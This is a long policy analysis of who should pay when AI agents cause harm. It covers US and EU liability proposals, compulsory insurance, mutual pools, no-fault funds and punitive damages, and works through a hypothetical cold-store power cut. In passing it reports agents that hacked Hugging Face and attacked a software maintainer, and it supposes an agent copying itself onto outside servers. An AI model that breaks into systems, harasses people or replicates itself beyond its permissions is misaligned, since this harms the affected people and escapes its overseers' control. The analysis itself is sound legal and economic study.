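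But the owners would have to show a defect, and a claimant who alleges a defective design generally has to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. It is unclear whether this requirement also applies to strict liability, because the clause refers to the careless-design ground but uses the phrase "unreasonably dangerous" from the strict one. If it applies to both, claimants would need much the same proof for strict liability as for negligence. The owners could point to an obvious alternative, an agent that asks a person before it cuts power to a full store.

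In other respects the bill favors victims. It covers financial and reputational injury, which American product liability law usually leaves out. It counts "unexpected skills or behaviors" as part of a product's design, so a developer couldn't escape liability by saying it never intended to create an ability. Claimants would have four years to sue after they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause, which would help a victim who learns of a breach months later. The matplotlib maintainer, who never found out who was running the agent that attacked him, could sue the developer instead if he could identify the model.

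Companies may not be able to sue under the bill. Its definition of "person" includes corporations, and its headings mention harm to businesses, but the clause on who may sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. A court that read the clause literally would not let the cold-store owners, PocketOS or Hugging Face sue. Congress could fix this by adding a few words to the clause.

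The bill also limits deployers' liability when the developer is within the court's reach and able to pay. The firm and the port would then be liable under it only if they had substantially modified the agents or intentionally misused them, so carelessness alone would not be enough. The owners could still bring a state negligence claim, since the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

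### Treating an agent's conduct as its company's

Weil proposes three changes to make AI companies liable for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. His comparison with an employee who hacks Hugging Face suggests that a company should be liable for an agent's act if the same act would have been wrongful for a human employee, however carefully the company supervised the agent.

In the cold-store case, a court would ask what a competent human would have done in each agent's place. A port controller who cut the power to a full store because a collection time had changed, without checking what was inside, would probably be careless. The port would then owe the owners $100m even if it had chosen and monitored its agent well. A human dispatcher could have sent the firm's messages without doing anything wrong, so the firm would owe nothing in tort. If both agents had behaved acceptably,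 the owners would still receive no compensation.

The rule also has to specify who counts as the agent's employer. That question didn't arise in OpenAI's own tests, because OpenAI both developed and ran the agents. In the cold store case, the comparison with employment suggests that the port is the employer, although Weil is mainly concerned with the companies that build AI.

Comparing an agent's conduct with a human's may not work for long. The Institute for Law & AI expects agents to copy themselves, delegate tasks to the copies, talk to hundreds of people at once and communicate in artificial languages. Judges and jurors would have to decide whether an act would have been unlawful for a human when no human could have done it. If the two agents had exchanged 400 messages in a second, asking how a careful controller would have read them would mean little.

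The institute's alternative is to give agents legal duties of their own. The law might, for example, forbid an agent to cut power to a store without confirming that the store is empty. An agent that broke this rule would have committed a wrong, and the company behind it could be vicariously liable. The agent would pay nothing, since it owns nothing. Somebody would have to write the duties in advance, and it is hard to think of a duty about power supplies before a cold store has failed.

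### Legal personhood with assets attached

A more radical proposal would make the agent itself the defendant and give it money of its own. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused. The Commission did not propose such a law.

Making the dispatch agent a legal person would increase the total the owners can collect only if an outside investor or insurer supplied the agent's money. Suppose instead that the law requires the agent to hold $20m, and the logistics firm supplies it out of its own $40m. If the firm remains liable alongside the agent, the owners can still collect only $50m: $20m from the agent, $20m from the firm and $10m from the insurer. If the agent's personhood releases the firm from liability, they collect $20m.

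Legal personhood would be most useful for an agent with no owner, like the self-funding one that Leibo and colleagues imagine. A court that recognised such an agent as a person could seize its earnings. For agents with a company behind them, a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, takes the opposite approach. It would declare that AI is not a legal person and bar companies from using the defence that a model acted on its own.

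### The case for leaving the law alone

The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable "for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, also argues that existing liability law works better than new rules. Roll Call reports that Hawley disagrees with the White House and much of his own party on this.

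Bessent has also refused to exempt AI companies from liability. He accused the labs of warning about a possible catastrophe while asking the government for a "liability shield", and said that they "can slow down any time they want to" (Pringle, 2026, *Government will not be 'liability shield' for AI labs amid safety standoff*). He said OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face incident.

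Courts can adapt existing law to a new kind of accident without waiting for Congress, and a statute written in 2026 may fit the agents of 2028 badly. But existing law does not reliably produce the result Bessent wants. A developer that took reasonable care is often not liable for harm caused by what it built, and a company that breaks into someone's servers by accident may have a good defence to a hacking claim. His principle is a better argument for Trahan's draft than for leaving the law unchanged.

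Other proposals in the Senate would create a federal duty of care. The draft Trump America AI Act would require developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026)). According to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026), a later draft by Senate negotiators combines a duty of care with federal power to block unsafe models, and would override state AI laws. A duty of care gives victims clearer grounds for a negligence claim, but doesn't help them when everyone was careful. If the override covered California's AB 316, it could also restore the defence that an agent acted autonomously.

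Senator Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would set a stricter standard for agents that act for consumers. Providers would have to behave as a prudent person would and could not use a contract to escape their duties (FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*). Those duties protect the provider's own users, so the cold-store owners could not rely on them.

### Immunity in return for safeguards

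Some proposals would reduce liability in exchange for disclosure or certification. The RISE Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would protect developers from claims over errors when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their AI to serve a client. To qualify, developers would have to publish documentation about their models. The protection would not cover fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional services. California's SB 813, as first drafted in 2025, would have let private bodies certify AI models and given the developers of certified models a defence against claims for injury and property damage.

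The exchange can benefit potential victims, even though it removes a defendant. Suppose an agent has a 2% yearly chance of causing a $100m loss, and the company responsible could pay half. Victims would then bear an average of $1m a year. If the company accepts an audit that cuts the chance to 0.5%, and in return owes nothing, they bear an average of $500,000 a year. But anyone who is harmed recovers nothing, and the benefit depends on the audit working and on the company being unwilling to accept it without immunity. If the law required the audit and kept the liability, victims would bear an average of $250,000 a year.

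The draft *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) would require frontier developers to be more open about their systems. In return, it would spare them differing state regulations during a three-year national "learning period". It would also reinforce the common law, the rules that judges develop case by case, so victims could still sue. This seems a better exchange than granting developers immunity, because disclosure gives claimants evidence that they could not use if developers were immune.

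### The withdrawn EU directive

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people harmed by AI sue under each country's fault-based law. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's carelessness led to the AI's harmful output. Claimants would still have had to prove the carelessness and that the output caused the damage. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year.

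Businesses lost more from the directive's withdrawal than consumers did. A family injured by a household robot can use the new Product Liability Directive, but that law excludes commercial property. The withdrawn directive would have applied to any loss that national law compensates, including $100m of commercial stock. It might have made it easier for the cold-store owners to link the port's carelessness to its agent's command, but some of that help applied only to high-risk systems, and the agents would probably not have counted as high-risk. The directive would not have helped the owners if the firm and the port had both been careful.

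### Whether developers or deployers can prevent harm more cheaply

These proposals differ mainly on who should pay first. One common answer in legal theory is the party that could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the cheapest cost avoider. Holding that party strictly liable gives it a reason to take precautions, and nobody has to prove in court what reasonable care would have been.

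In the cold-store case, the port could have blocked power cuts to a full store for $2,000 a year. Suppose that a developer could achieve the same result for $5m a year by training its model to check with a person first. If 10,000 customers use the model to control equipment, the training costs $500 per customer, much less than a separate block for each. If only 1,000 do, it costs $5,000 per customer, and the deployers should install the blocks themselves. The costs are equal at 2,500 customers.

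This comparison overstates what the developer can do, because training is unlikely to work as well as a block. The port also knows which switch supplies the cold store and whether there is food in it, whereas the developer may not know that its model controls a cold store. But the developer is better placed to prevent hacking. It can test a model's hacking skills before release and add safeguards that protect every customer, while a small deployer may not know what the model can do. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* asks whether users, including small businesses with little technical expertise, should really bear all the risks of an AI system's decisions.

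A single rule for all harm by agents will often put the loss on the wrong company. It would make more sense to hold developers strictly liable for dangerous behaviour they can test for, such as hacking, and deployers strictly liable for the equipment and permissions they give an agent. Trahan's draft, as reported, fits cases of dangerous behaviour better than cases involving equipment and permissions.

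Contracts could correct some of the legislature's mistakes about who should be liable. A developer that is liable for losses at cold stores can charge more for agents that control power, or refuse to supply a port that has no block. If it expects $20m of claims a year from 10,000 customers, it has to add an average of $2,000 to each customer's annual bill, and careful ports will pay for careless ones unless the developer can tell them apart. The AI LEAD Act would void contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, and the Future of Life Institute's model bill would void terms that shift a frontier developer's liability to other businesses. These provisions would protect a small deployer from signing away its rights, but they could also stop a developer from recovering the cost of claims from a port that ignored its warnings.

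Another solution is to let the victim sue all the companies involved and have them divide the loss among themselves. The institute's bill would allow joint and several liability for developers, distributors and deployers, with shares based on each party's contribution. The owners would then not have to know whose precaution was cheapest. The companies would still spend money arguing over their shares, and they would pass some of that cost on to customers. ARI's *AI Liability Report* (2025) recommends that researchers study how several approaches to liability for autonomous agents could work together.

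### Small and open developers

Critics warn that liability will slow the industry. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act and another of Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier thinks that different liability rules in each state would put smaller developers at a disadvantage, and that the norms of AI development are too new for tort law to rely on (Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*).

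Weil replies that removing state rules would leave an accountability vacuum. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, he also argues that a company's liability grows with the danger it creates. A small developer whose agent schedules hairdressers' appointments will face few large claims under any rule, but an annual licensing requirement might cost that developer as much as it costs OpenAI.

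The reply is sound for damages but weaker for legal costs. If defending a lawsuit costs $1m, a start-up with $2m loses half its money even if it wins, while a large developer hardly notices. Strict liability might shorten some of these cases, because nobody has to argue about reasonable care. In a $100m accident, though, limited liability already favours the start-up, since it can lose only $2m and its victims bear the rest. Small developers therefore have a better case for help with insurance and legal costs than for an exemption.

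Developers who publish their models for anyone to download have a stronger objection. They may earn nothing from the model, and they can't monitor or withdraw it. The AI LEAD Act would still treat them as developers and hold them strictly liable for products that were defective when sold or distributed, even if nobody paid. A developer could escape liability if an unexpected modification was the sole cause of the harm, but one that invites people to adapt its model will find it hard to argue that an adaptation was unexpected.

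The EU's Product Liability Directive exempts non-commercial publishers of open models and instead holds liable the company that builds a commercial product on the model. In the cold store, that would be the integrator. This is a reasonable compromise for most open models, but it is less convincing for a model that can hack into hospitals or power stations. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, so the publisher's decision to release it is the last point at which a single company can prevent the harm.

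### When the named payer has too little money

Suppose the CLAIM Act were law and the dispatch agent ran on a model from a developer with $2m. The developer would owe the owners $100m but could pay only $2m. If the developer were liable instead of the logistics firm, the uncovered loss would rise from $50m to $98m. If both were liable, the owners would collect $52m and the uncovered loss would fall to $48m. A legislature should therefore make the developer liable while keeping the deployer liable too.

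The AI LEAD Act partly deals with this problem. If a developer were insolvent or outside the court's reach, the deployer could be liable in its place, to the same extent. A court could release a deployer that did nothing wrong only if the developer was part of the case and able to pay any likely judgment. Foreign developers would also have to appoint someone living in the US to receive legal papers, which would make them easier to sue but wouldn't increase what they could pay. With the $2m developer insolvent, the owners could pursue the logistics firm, but its assets and insurance would still cover at most $50m.

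Making a poor company liable doesn't make it much more careful either, because a company with $2m can lose only $2m, whether it is an independent developer or the subsidiary of a rich group. The punitive damages that Weil favours wouldn't change that. A rich developer could also put its riskiest agents into such a subsidiary, and the liable company would then be one that can't pay.

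## Securing money in advance for harm nobody could pay

A liable company may have too little money to pay for the harm, so a legislature can require someone to secure the money before an agent starts work. The table compares the main ways of doing this, along with a form of damages meant for disasters that no company could pay for.

| Arrangement | Who pays in | What triggers payment | Ceiling | Effect on care |
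|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance or bond | Each deployer or developer | The company is liable | The amount the law requires | Strong if the price follows the risk |
| Mutual pool | Companies in one industry | An accident involving a member | The members' funds and reinsurance | Depends on inspections |
| Layered cover | The company first, then its industry | A loss too big for the layer below | The top layer | Depends on who pays for each layer |
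| No-fault fund | Usually an industry, through a levy | Harm of a listed kind | The fund's own rules | Weak unless careless companies repay the fund |
| State as last insurer | Taxpayers, or companies through fees | A loss above all private cover | Whatever the state promises | Weak unless fees follow the risk |
| Punitive damages | The liable company | A small accident that revealed a much larger risk | What the company can pay | Strong only for rich companies |

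### Compulsory insurance and bonds

The simplest rule requires each company to prove it could pay for a set amount of harm, as some regulators already require for driverless cars. Weil and colleagues think the case for compulsory cover is stronger for developers of AI agents than for makers of driverless cars, because an individual developer's liabilities are likely to vary much more.

American owners of underground fuel tanks can prove their ability to pay with insurance, a guarantee, a letter of credit, a trust fund, a surety bond or a state fund, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2014). With a surety bond, an insurer promises to pay up to a fixed sum if the company goes out of business and leaves a bill unpaid. Companies with few assets usually choose a surety bond over depositing their own cash, as Boomhower (2015) explains in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy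 Markets*.

Compulsory cover can also make a company more careful. In the earlier example, a $1m safeguard cuts the yearly chance of the cold-store loss from 2% to 0.5%, but the logistics firm has only $40m to lose, so it doesn't buy the safeguard. Suppose the law makes the firm strictly liable and requires $60m of insurance that covers harm by agents. If the insurer charges only its expected payout, the premium is $1.2m a year without the safeguard and $300,000 with it. The safeguard also cuts the firm's expected loss of its own assets from $800,000 to $200,000 a year. In total, the safeguard saves the firm $1.5m a year, the same amount it saves society, so the firm buys it.

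This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard is there. If it can't, it charges $1.2m either way, the safeguard saves the firm only $600,000, and it again isn't worth buying. This is moral hazard, where insured companies take less care because someone else bears part of the loss. Boomhower points out that compulsory cover still does some good, because the premium acts like a tax on the risky activity. If the dispatch agent saves the firm $1.8m a year, the firm will run it without insurance, since its own expected loss is only $800,000. Compulsory insurance raises the firm's expected cost to $2m, so it stops using the agent unless it can prove to the insurer that the agent is safe.

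### The Texas bonding rule for oil and gas producers

Texas provides some of the best evidence on how companies respond to bond requirements. Its oil and gas industry includes thousands of small companies, and a producer that goes bankrupt can leave wells unplugged, which may pollute groundwater. In 2001 the state extended its bond requirement to every producer.

Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the rule's effects by comparing Texas producers that had to comply at different times. Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, starting in March 2002. The renewal month depended on when the producer had first applied for a licence, so those that had to comply in March were much like those that had until the following February. Differences in output between them during that year were therefore probably due to the rule. As a check, Boomhower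 looked for the same pattern in the surrounding years and found that licence renewal had no measurable effect.

The rule immediately pushed about 6% of producers out of the market, most of them small and more likely to have poor environmental records. The share of producers leaving in a year rose from 16.5% to 28.3% in the smallest fifth and from 7.0% to 7.1% in the largest fifth, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by about 4%, while the largest 20% did not change theirs.

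Environmental damage also fell. Producers leaving the industry abandoned about 16 unplugged wells a month before the rule and about 3 a month afterwards, and the rate of rule violations fell by about 23%. Something else could explain part of the change, because these figures only compare the periods before and after the rule. But violations of water protection rules fell only among small drillers, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Small drillers were the most likely to have been relying on bankruptcy, so the bond requirement is the most plausible cause.

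The bonds were still far too small, covering only one-sixth of Texas's cleanup costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). The Texas Tribune (2025) reports that the state still had nearly 8,900 wells whose owners were bankrupt or no longer existed. If a rule for AI agents required cover for only one-sixth of the cold-store loss, the firm would have $16.7m of insurance and $40m of assets, leaving the owners of the goods $43.3m short.

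Companies can also pass a risk to someone who can't pay for it. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarises a study of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states, including Texas. About 8% of the wells change operators in a typical year. Five years after a transfer, wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than wells that had not changed hands. The wells least likely to be plugged were those that small companies ran or bought. Some of these sales are innocent, though, since a small company with low costs may be able to keep an old well running profitably.

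As in Texas, deployers with few assets will probably respond most to compulsory cover, and some will stop using risky agents. It would be a loss, though, if a start-up with a safe agent left the market because it couldn't prove to an insurer that the agent was safe. Legislators should also expect large companies to hand risky agents to contractors or subsidiaries, so the required cover should depend on how much damage an agent could do, not on the size of the company running it.

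Enforcement would be harder for agents than for wells. A well stays in one place, its operator needs a yearly licence, and plugging it typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000. Most deployers need no licence to run an agent, and the possible damage ranges from a mistaken egg order to a ruined warehouse. A legislature would probably have to start with agents that pass through a checkpoint, such as those that connect to a port's equipment or a bank's payment system. It could then require the port or bank to ask for proof of cover.

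### Private insurance for underground fuel tanks

The evidence on fuel tanks shows more directly how the price of cover affects how careful people are. In the late 1980s, federal rules began requiring petrol stations and other owners of underground tanks to show that they could pay for leaks, generally with at least $1m of cover per leak. Station owners protested that private insurance was expensive and hard to find. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana responded by setting up state funds that any owner could join for a small flat fee, which was the same for a rusting 30-year-old tank as for a new one. Fuel taxes paid most of the cost.

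By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds had run out of money. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, while Michigan closed its fund to new claims, so tank owners there had to buy private insurance from July 1995. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, compared leaks and spills in the three states before and after Michigan's change.

| State | Cover after mid-1995 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1990–94 | Yearly leaks per 100 sites, 1996–2003 | Fall |
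|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Private insurance | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | State fund | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | State fund | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell in all three states as owners replaced or closed old tanks to meet federal technical standards, but Michigan's rate fell by about 1.5 leaks per 100 sites more than Illinois's. Over eight years, that difference amounts to about 3,200 fewer leaks. Each cleanup cost $125,000 on average, so Michigan avoided about $400m in cleanup costs.

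This was probably because private insurers charged more for riskier tanks. One charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank at least 35 years old. Over 30 years, a double-walled tank brought premium savings worth more than $5,300 in present value, but cost only about $2,600 to $3,000 extra. Another insurer refused to cover old bare-steel tanks without corrosion protection.

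Michigan started with the most leaks and slightly older tanks, so it may have had more room to improve anyway. Yin and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Michigan's sites closed at about the same rate as its neighbours', so the fall in leaks wasn't due to more closures. Owners with private insurance might have hidden leaks to keep their premiums down, but they risked fines of $11,000 a day, and inspectors checked the ground whenever an owner removed a tank. The result still rests on one state's change of policy.

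The study compares private insurance with a state fund, but compares neither with having no compulsory cover. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) make the broader case for a mandate. Fines don't deter a small company that can declare bankruptcy, and regulators don't have the staff to check every company's safety practices. Regulators can much more easily check that a company has insurance, and the insurer then has a financial reason to check the company's safety practices.

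That argument is attractive for AI agents, since few regulators could judge whether a dispatch agent is safe. An insurer could base its price on the agent's permissions, the quality of its logs, and whether a person approves dangerous commands, much as it would use a tank's age and walls. But a software update can change an agent overnight, whereas a tank corrodes slowly. Thousands of agents may also share one faulty model and could fail together, while tanks at different petrol stations rarely leak for the same reason on the same day.

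### Premiums that misjudge the risk

Insurers have so little experience with agents that they will misprice cover for some of them. Suppose the logistics firm's insurer wrongly believes that the dispatch agent is already safe and charges $300,000 a year for $60m of cover. Without the safeguard, claims will average $1.2m a year, so the insurer loses an average of $900,000 a year. The low premium also gives the firm too little reason to buy the safeguard. If the insurer makes the same mistake with thousands of customers, it may go bankrupt, leaving victims with neither a defendant nor an insurer able to pay.

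If premiums are too high, companies may give up safe, useful agents. A careful firm charged $1.2m instead of $300,000 may decide that a human dispatcher is cheaper.

But prices don't have to be exact to improve safety. The safeguard costs $1m and saves the firm $600,000 in expected losses of its own assets, so any discount above $400,000 makes it worth buying. The correct discount is $900,000, so an insurer could offer less than half of that and still persuade the firm to buy the safeguard. A requirement to buy insurance could start with agents whose safeguards are easy to inspect, such as a block that physically prevents a power cut, because the insurer is less likely to get the discount badly wrong.

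### Mutual pools

If ordinary insurers refuse to cover AI agents, the companies that use the agents could insure one another. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) bases a proposal for AI on the Protection and Indemnity clubs that shipowners created in the nineteenth century. A British law of 1854 had exposed shipowners to large claims for injuries and damage that insurers did not want to cover. The first club opened in 1855, and its members paid into a common fund that covered claims against any of them.

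Twelve clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage, by Afroze's figures. When a claim exceeds $10m, the clubs share it. They jointly buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, up to $3.1bn for a single claim. Above that, agreements between the clubs provide a backstop of about $9bn. US nuclear power plants also have layered cover, under the Price-Anderson Act. With layered cover, one company or club pays for a small accident and many share the cost of a large one, so each member can run a risk that would bankrupt it alone.

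Afroze proposes separate AI pools for finance, healthcare and human resources, with AI suppliers and users as members. Each pool would pay the first $50m of a claim. All the pools would share the part between $50m and $500m, and reinsurance would cover losses above that. Victims would claim directly from the pool without proving fault. The pool would then recover the money from any member whose negligence or rule-breaking caused the harm. Afroze thinks the pools would need protection from antitrust law because competitors would be agreeing on prices and safety standards.

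Afroze also argues that mutual ownership gives members a reason to prevent accidents, since everyone pays for a big loss. But sharing losses also means that each member pays little for its own carelessness. In a pool of 1,000 equal members, a member that causes a $50m loss pays only $50,000 of it, unless the pool can show negligence or raises that member's later contributions. The clubs' power to inspect ships, raise fees and refuse cover probably does more to keep shipowners careful. Afroze would give AI pools similar powers, including the right to suspend a member's cover until it fixes a problem.

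Membership would be compulsory only for larger users, such as organisations that use AI to make more than 10,000 employment decisions a year. This would leave out many of the small deployers least able to pay for harm. A logistics company with a single agent might make few decisions, but one of them could spoil $100m of goods. For agents that control equipment, a threshold based on the largest plausible loss would work better.

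The comparison with ships is weakest where many agents share a model. A collision usually involves two ships, so the other members can still pay. The $10bn loss in the earlier example of 10,000 agents on one model exceeds even the backstop that shipowners have built up over 170 years, and many members would be facing claims just as the pool asked them for more money. A pool could reduce this problem by recruiting members that use different models, or by sharing losses with pools outside AI.

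### No-fault funds

A no-fault fund pays victims for listed kinds of harm, whether or not anyone was careless. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) cites the industry-funded US programme for vaccine injuries, which has paid out more than $4bn since the 1980s. Such a fund would pay the owners in the cold-store case even if the firm and the port had both taken reasonable care, but the owners would still need logs to show that AI agents had shut the store down.

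The fund needs a list of harms and a payment schedule, and both are harder to write for agents than for vaccines. Haykel suggests starting with a narrow pilot, such as one covering unauthorised transactions above a minimum amount by financial agents, where the loss is easy to calculate. Charges for a fund that covered every kind of business disruption would be hard to set, because there is little data on how often agents cause it.

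Voluntary funds also face adverse selection, because developers with safe agents may leave to avoid paying for harm caused by careless competitors. Compulsory membership solves this, but members may still take less care if the fund will pay for any harm they cause.

Fuel-tank funds also had trouble refusing to pay when tank owners broke the rules. An EPA official told Yin and colleagues that state administrators did not always use their power to withhold money, because the polluted site needed cleaning whoever was to blame. A fund for harm by AI agents would have the same problem. If it refused to compensate the cold-store owners because the port had ignored a safety rule, it would punish them for the port's violation.

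The US Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund is better designed. As Haykel describes it, the fund pays victims when the responsible company can't or won't, then tries to recover the money from the company. Victims don't have to wait for the recovery, and a company with assets still has a reason to be careful. The fund's members or taxpayers pay only what it fails to recover.

Article 8(5) of the EU's new Product Liability Directive lets member countries set up schemes of this kind for victims who can find no liable party, or whose liable party is insolvent. Countries don't have to create one, so the article doesn't guarantee compensation. A scheme limited to the harm that the Directive covers would not compensate the owners of $100m of commercial stock. A country that wanted to protect businesses too would need a broader scheme under its own law.

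### The state as last insurer

Some losses are too large for any private arrangement to cover. Trout and colleagues expect almost no private insurance for agent-caused losses above about $50bn. A state can handle rare disasters of that size better than an insurer because it can borrow or raise taxes afterwards, instead of keeping billions of dollars idle in case thousands of agents fail together.

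Governments already insure bank deposits and some pensions, and they often charge everyone the same price regardless of risk. This can go wrong, as it did with the fuel-tank funds. By one estimate, Michigan needed $234m to rescue its fund and meet existing claims.

If the state covers losses above a ceiling, it may be subsidising the AI industry. Suppose a developer has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing $100bn of damage. The law limits its liability to $10bn and the state pays the other $90bn. This free cover is worth an average of $90m a year. A competitor that builds safer, less powerful agents gets no such subsidy, so the ceiling favours the more dangerous product.

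How much the ceiling changes behaviour depends on the developer's wealth. If an accident causes $100bn of harm, a company with only $10bn could never have paid the other $90bn, so the ceiling doesn't make it less careful, and state cover moves the loss from victims to taxpayers. A company with $150bn could have paid the full amount, so the ceiling removes most of its reason to prevent the accident. It makes more sense for the state to guarantee payment to victims without limiting what the company owes. The state could then recover as much of the debt as the company can pay, and charge a yearly fee based on the risk.

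Such a fee would be very hard to set for disasters that have never happened, but a fee of zero is almost certainly too low. In the example, even a fee of $30m would make the developer pay a third of the average cost it imposes on the state.

### Punitive damages for uninsurable risk

Weil has proposed making companies pay for a possible catastrophe before it happens. Weil and colleagues describe the idea as allowing punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, in "near miss" cases. These are accidents small enough for the company to pay for, but associated with a risk too large to insure.

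Suppose an AI system has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1tn disaster. The expected loss is $100m. No company could pay $1tn, so the threat of a lawsuit after the disaster gives the developer too little reason to prevent it. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance of a smaller accident that reveals the same danger, for example an agent that copies itself onto a few outside servers before engineers stop it. To make the developer face the full expected loss of $100m, a court would have to add $100m ÷ 0.01, or $10bn, to the compensation for the smaller accident. (This ignores whatever the developer would have paid after the disaster itself.)

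The calculation depends on two probabilities that nobody can measure well. The correct amount falls to $1bn if the chance of disaster is really 1 in 100,000, or if the smaller accident has a 10% chance instead of 1%. A jury could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and a developer would spend heavily on experts to convince it that the accident was unrelated to any larger danger.

The proposal also needs a defendant that can pay. A developer with liquidity like Anthropic's $146.6bn could pay $10bn, and would have a strong reason to avoid having to. The logistics firm could pay at most $50m, including its insurance. The damages are meant to make it bear an expected cost of $100m, but a 1% chance of losing $50m is an expected cost of $500,000, or 0.5% of that. For a start-up with $2m, the same chance is an expected cost of $20,000.

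Compulsory insurance could cover damages that a developer can't pay. Weil has also proposed requiring insurance for training and deploying advanced AI systems. If a small developer had to insure against a 1% chance of $10bn in punitive damages, a fair premium would be $100m a year, equal to the expected loss from the disaster. Few small developers could afford that, so most would have to build something less dangerous. But private insurers might not offer $10bn of such cover, and some US states don't allow insurance for punitive damages. A legislature that adopted the proposal would have to change those rules.

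Punitive damages don't compensate the victims of the disaster if it happens anyway. Under ordinary rules, most or all of the $10bn could go to whoever suffered the smaller accident, perhaps a company with a few infected servers. Congress could direct the punitive damages into a fund for later victims. It should also let people claiming compensation collect first, because otherwise a $10bn punitive award could use up the assets needed to pay them.

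### Covering the cold store's missing $50m to $60m

Suppose first that the law requires the logistics firm to carry $60m of insurance against harm by its agents, instead of its existing $10m policy. If a court holds the firm liable for the whole loss, the insurance pays $60m and the firm's assets raise $40m, just enough to cover the owners' losses. But if a bank has first claim on $15m of those assets, the owners are at least $15m short. Requiring $100m of insurance would avoid this shortfall, at a fair premium of $2m a year without the safeguard or $500,000 with it.

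Suppose instead that a pool like Afroze's covers logistics companies and ports, and the owners claim $100m from it. The logistics pool pays the first $50m and all the pools share the other $50m. If the firm was negligent, the pool can recover up to $50m from the firm and its existing policy, or $40m if the policy excludes AI. That leaves the members to pay $50m to $60m, or $50,000 to $60,000 each if there are 1,000 members of equal size.

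| Situation | Owners' loss now | With $60m of compulsory insurance | With the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm is liable and its $10m policy pays | $50m | $0 | $0 |
| The firm is liable and its policy excludes AI | $60m | $0 | $0 |
| The firm and the port both took reasonable care | $100m | $100m | $0 |

As the third row shows, compulsory liability insurance doesn't help the owners if no one is liable under negligence law. Strict liability for deployers would fix this. Without strict liability, the owners need the pool or a no-fault fund.

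The pool gives a firm less reason to take care than compulsory insurance does, because the firm bears little of the cost of an accident unless the pool inspects the firm's agents or can prove negligence. The two could be combined. Insurance would pay first whenever the firm was liable, with lower premiums for firms that used the safeguard, and the pool would pay only when nobody was liable or the insurance ran out. If a shutdown with no liable party happened once in ten years among the 1,000 members, the pool would need an average of $10m a year, or $10,000 from each member.

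## Deciding whether agents' capabilities should be scaled back

Strict liability, insurance and compensation funds let agents work and make somebody pay for the harm they cause. A legislature could instead scale agents back by reducing their abilities, permissions, independence, numbers or places of use. Matthias posed an early version of this choice in 2004, when he wrote that society must either stop using machines that learn as they work or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of what they do.

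### Matthias's choice and two replies to it

Matthias thought that giving up the machines was unrealistic. Tasks such as traffic control and automated diagnosis are too complex for programs that people can check step by step, and he doubted that most citizens would accept going without them. One of his examples is a system for rural areas without a senior pathologist, which looks for lung cancer in microscope images. An expert who confirmed each diagnosis could take responsibility for it, but a clinic with such an expert wouldn't need the machine. He also argued that some of these machines are bound to make mistakes. A lift controller that learns by trial and error has to try some things that turn out badly, and it may leave an executive waiting for half an hour.

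Krook describes the same choice for AI agents, between banning them and accepting a liability gap, but his own proposals avoid both. He would make users criminally liable, without proof of intent, for risks that are common knowledge, and would create similar offences for developers whose agents cause public harm. Criminal penalties might deter some harm, though they would not normally compensate victims.

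Another reply is that the gap does not exist. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard disagrees with both pessimists who want AI drastically scaled back or halted and optimists who hope to bridge the gap. The legal scholar John Danaher summarises the argument as a dilemma. If investigators can trace an outcome to people, those people are responsible and there is no gap. If they can't, and it makes no sense to blame a machine, then nobody deserves blame and it is a mistake to demand a culprit.

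If Tigard is right, the lack of a culprit is no reason to ban an agent. But the owners of the goods in the cold store care more about recovering their $100m than about finding someone to blame. They could accept that the logistics firm and the port were both blameless and still be $100m poorer. Tigard's argument removes one reason for scaling agents back, but the owners' loss is still uncompensated.

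Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that responsibility gaps exist and welcomes them in tragic choices, where someone has to sacrifice one moral obligation to meet another. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it will wrong one of them whatever she does, and may suffer guilt and public blame. A machine can make the choice without suffering, but this spares people only if nobody then looks for a human to blame, so the relief depends on leaving the gap open.

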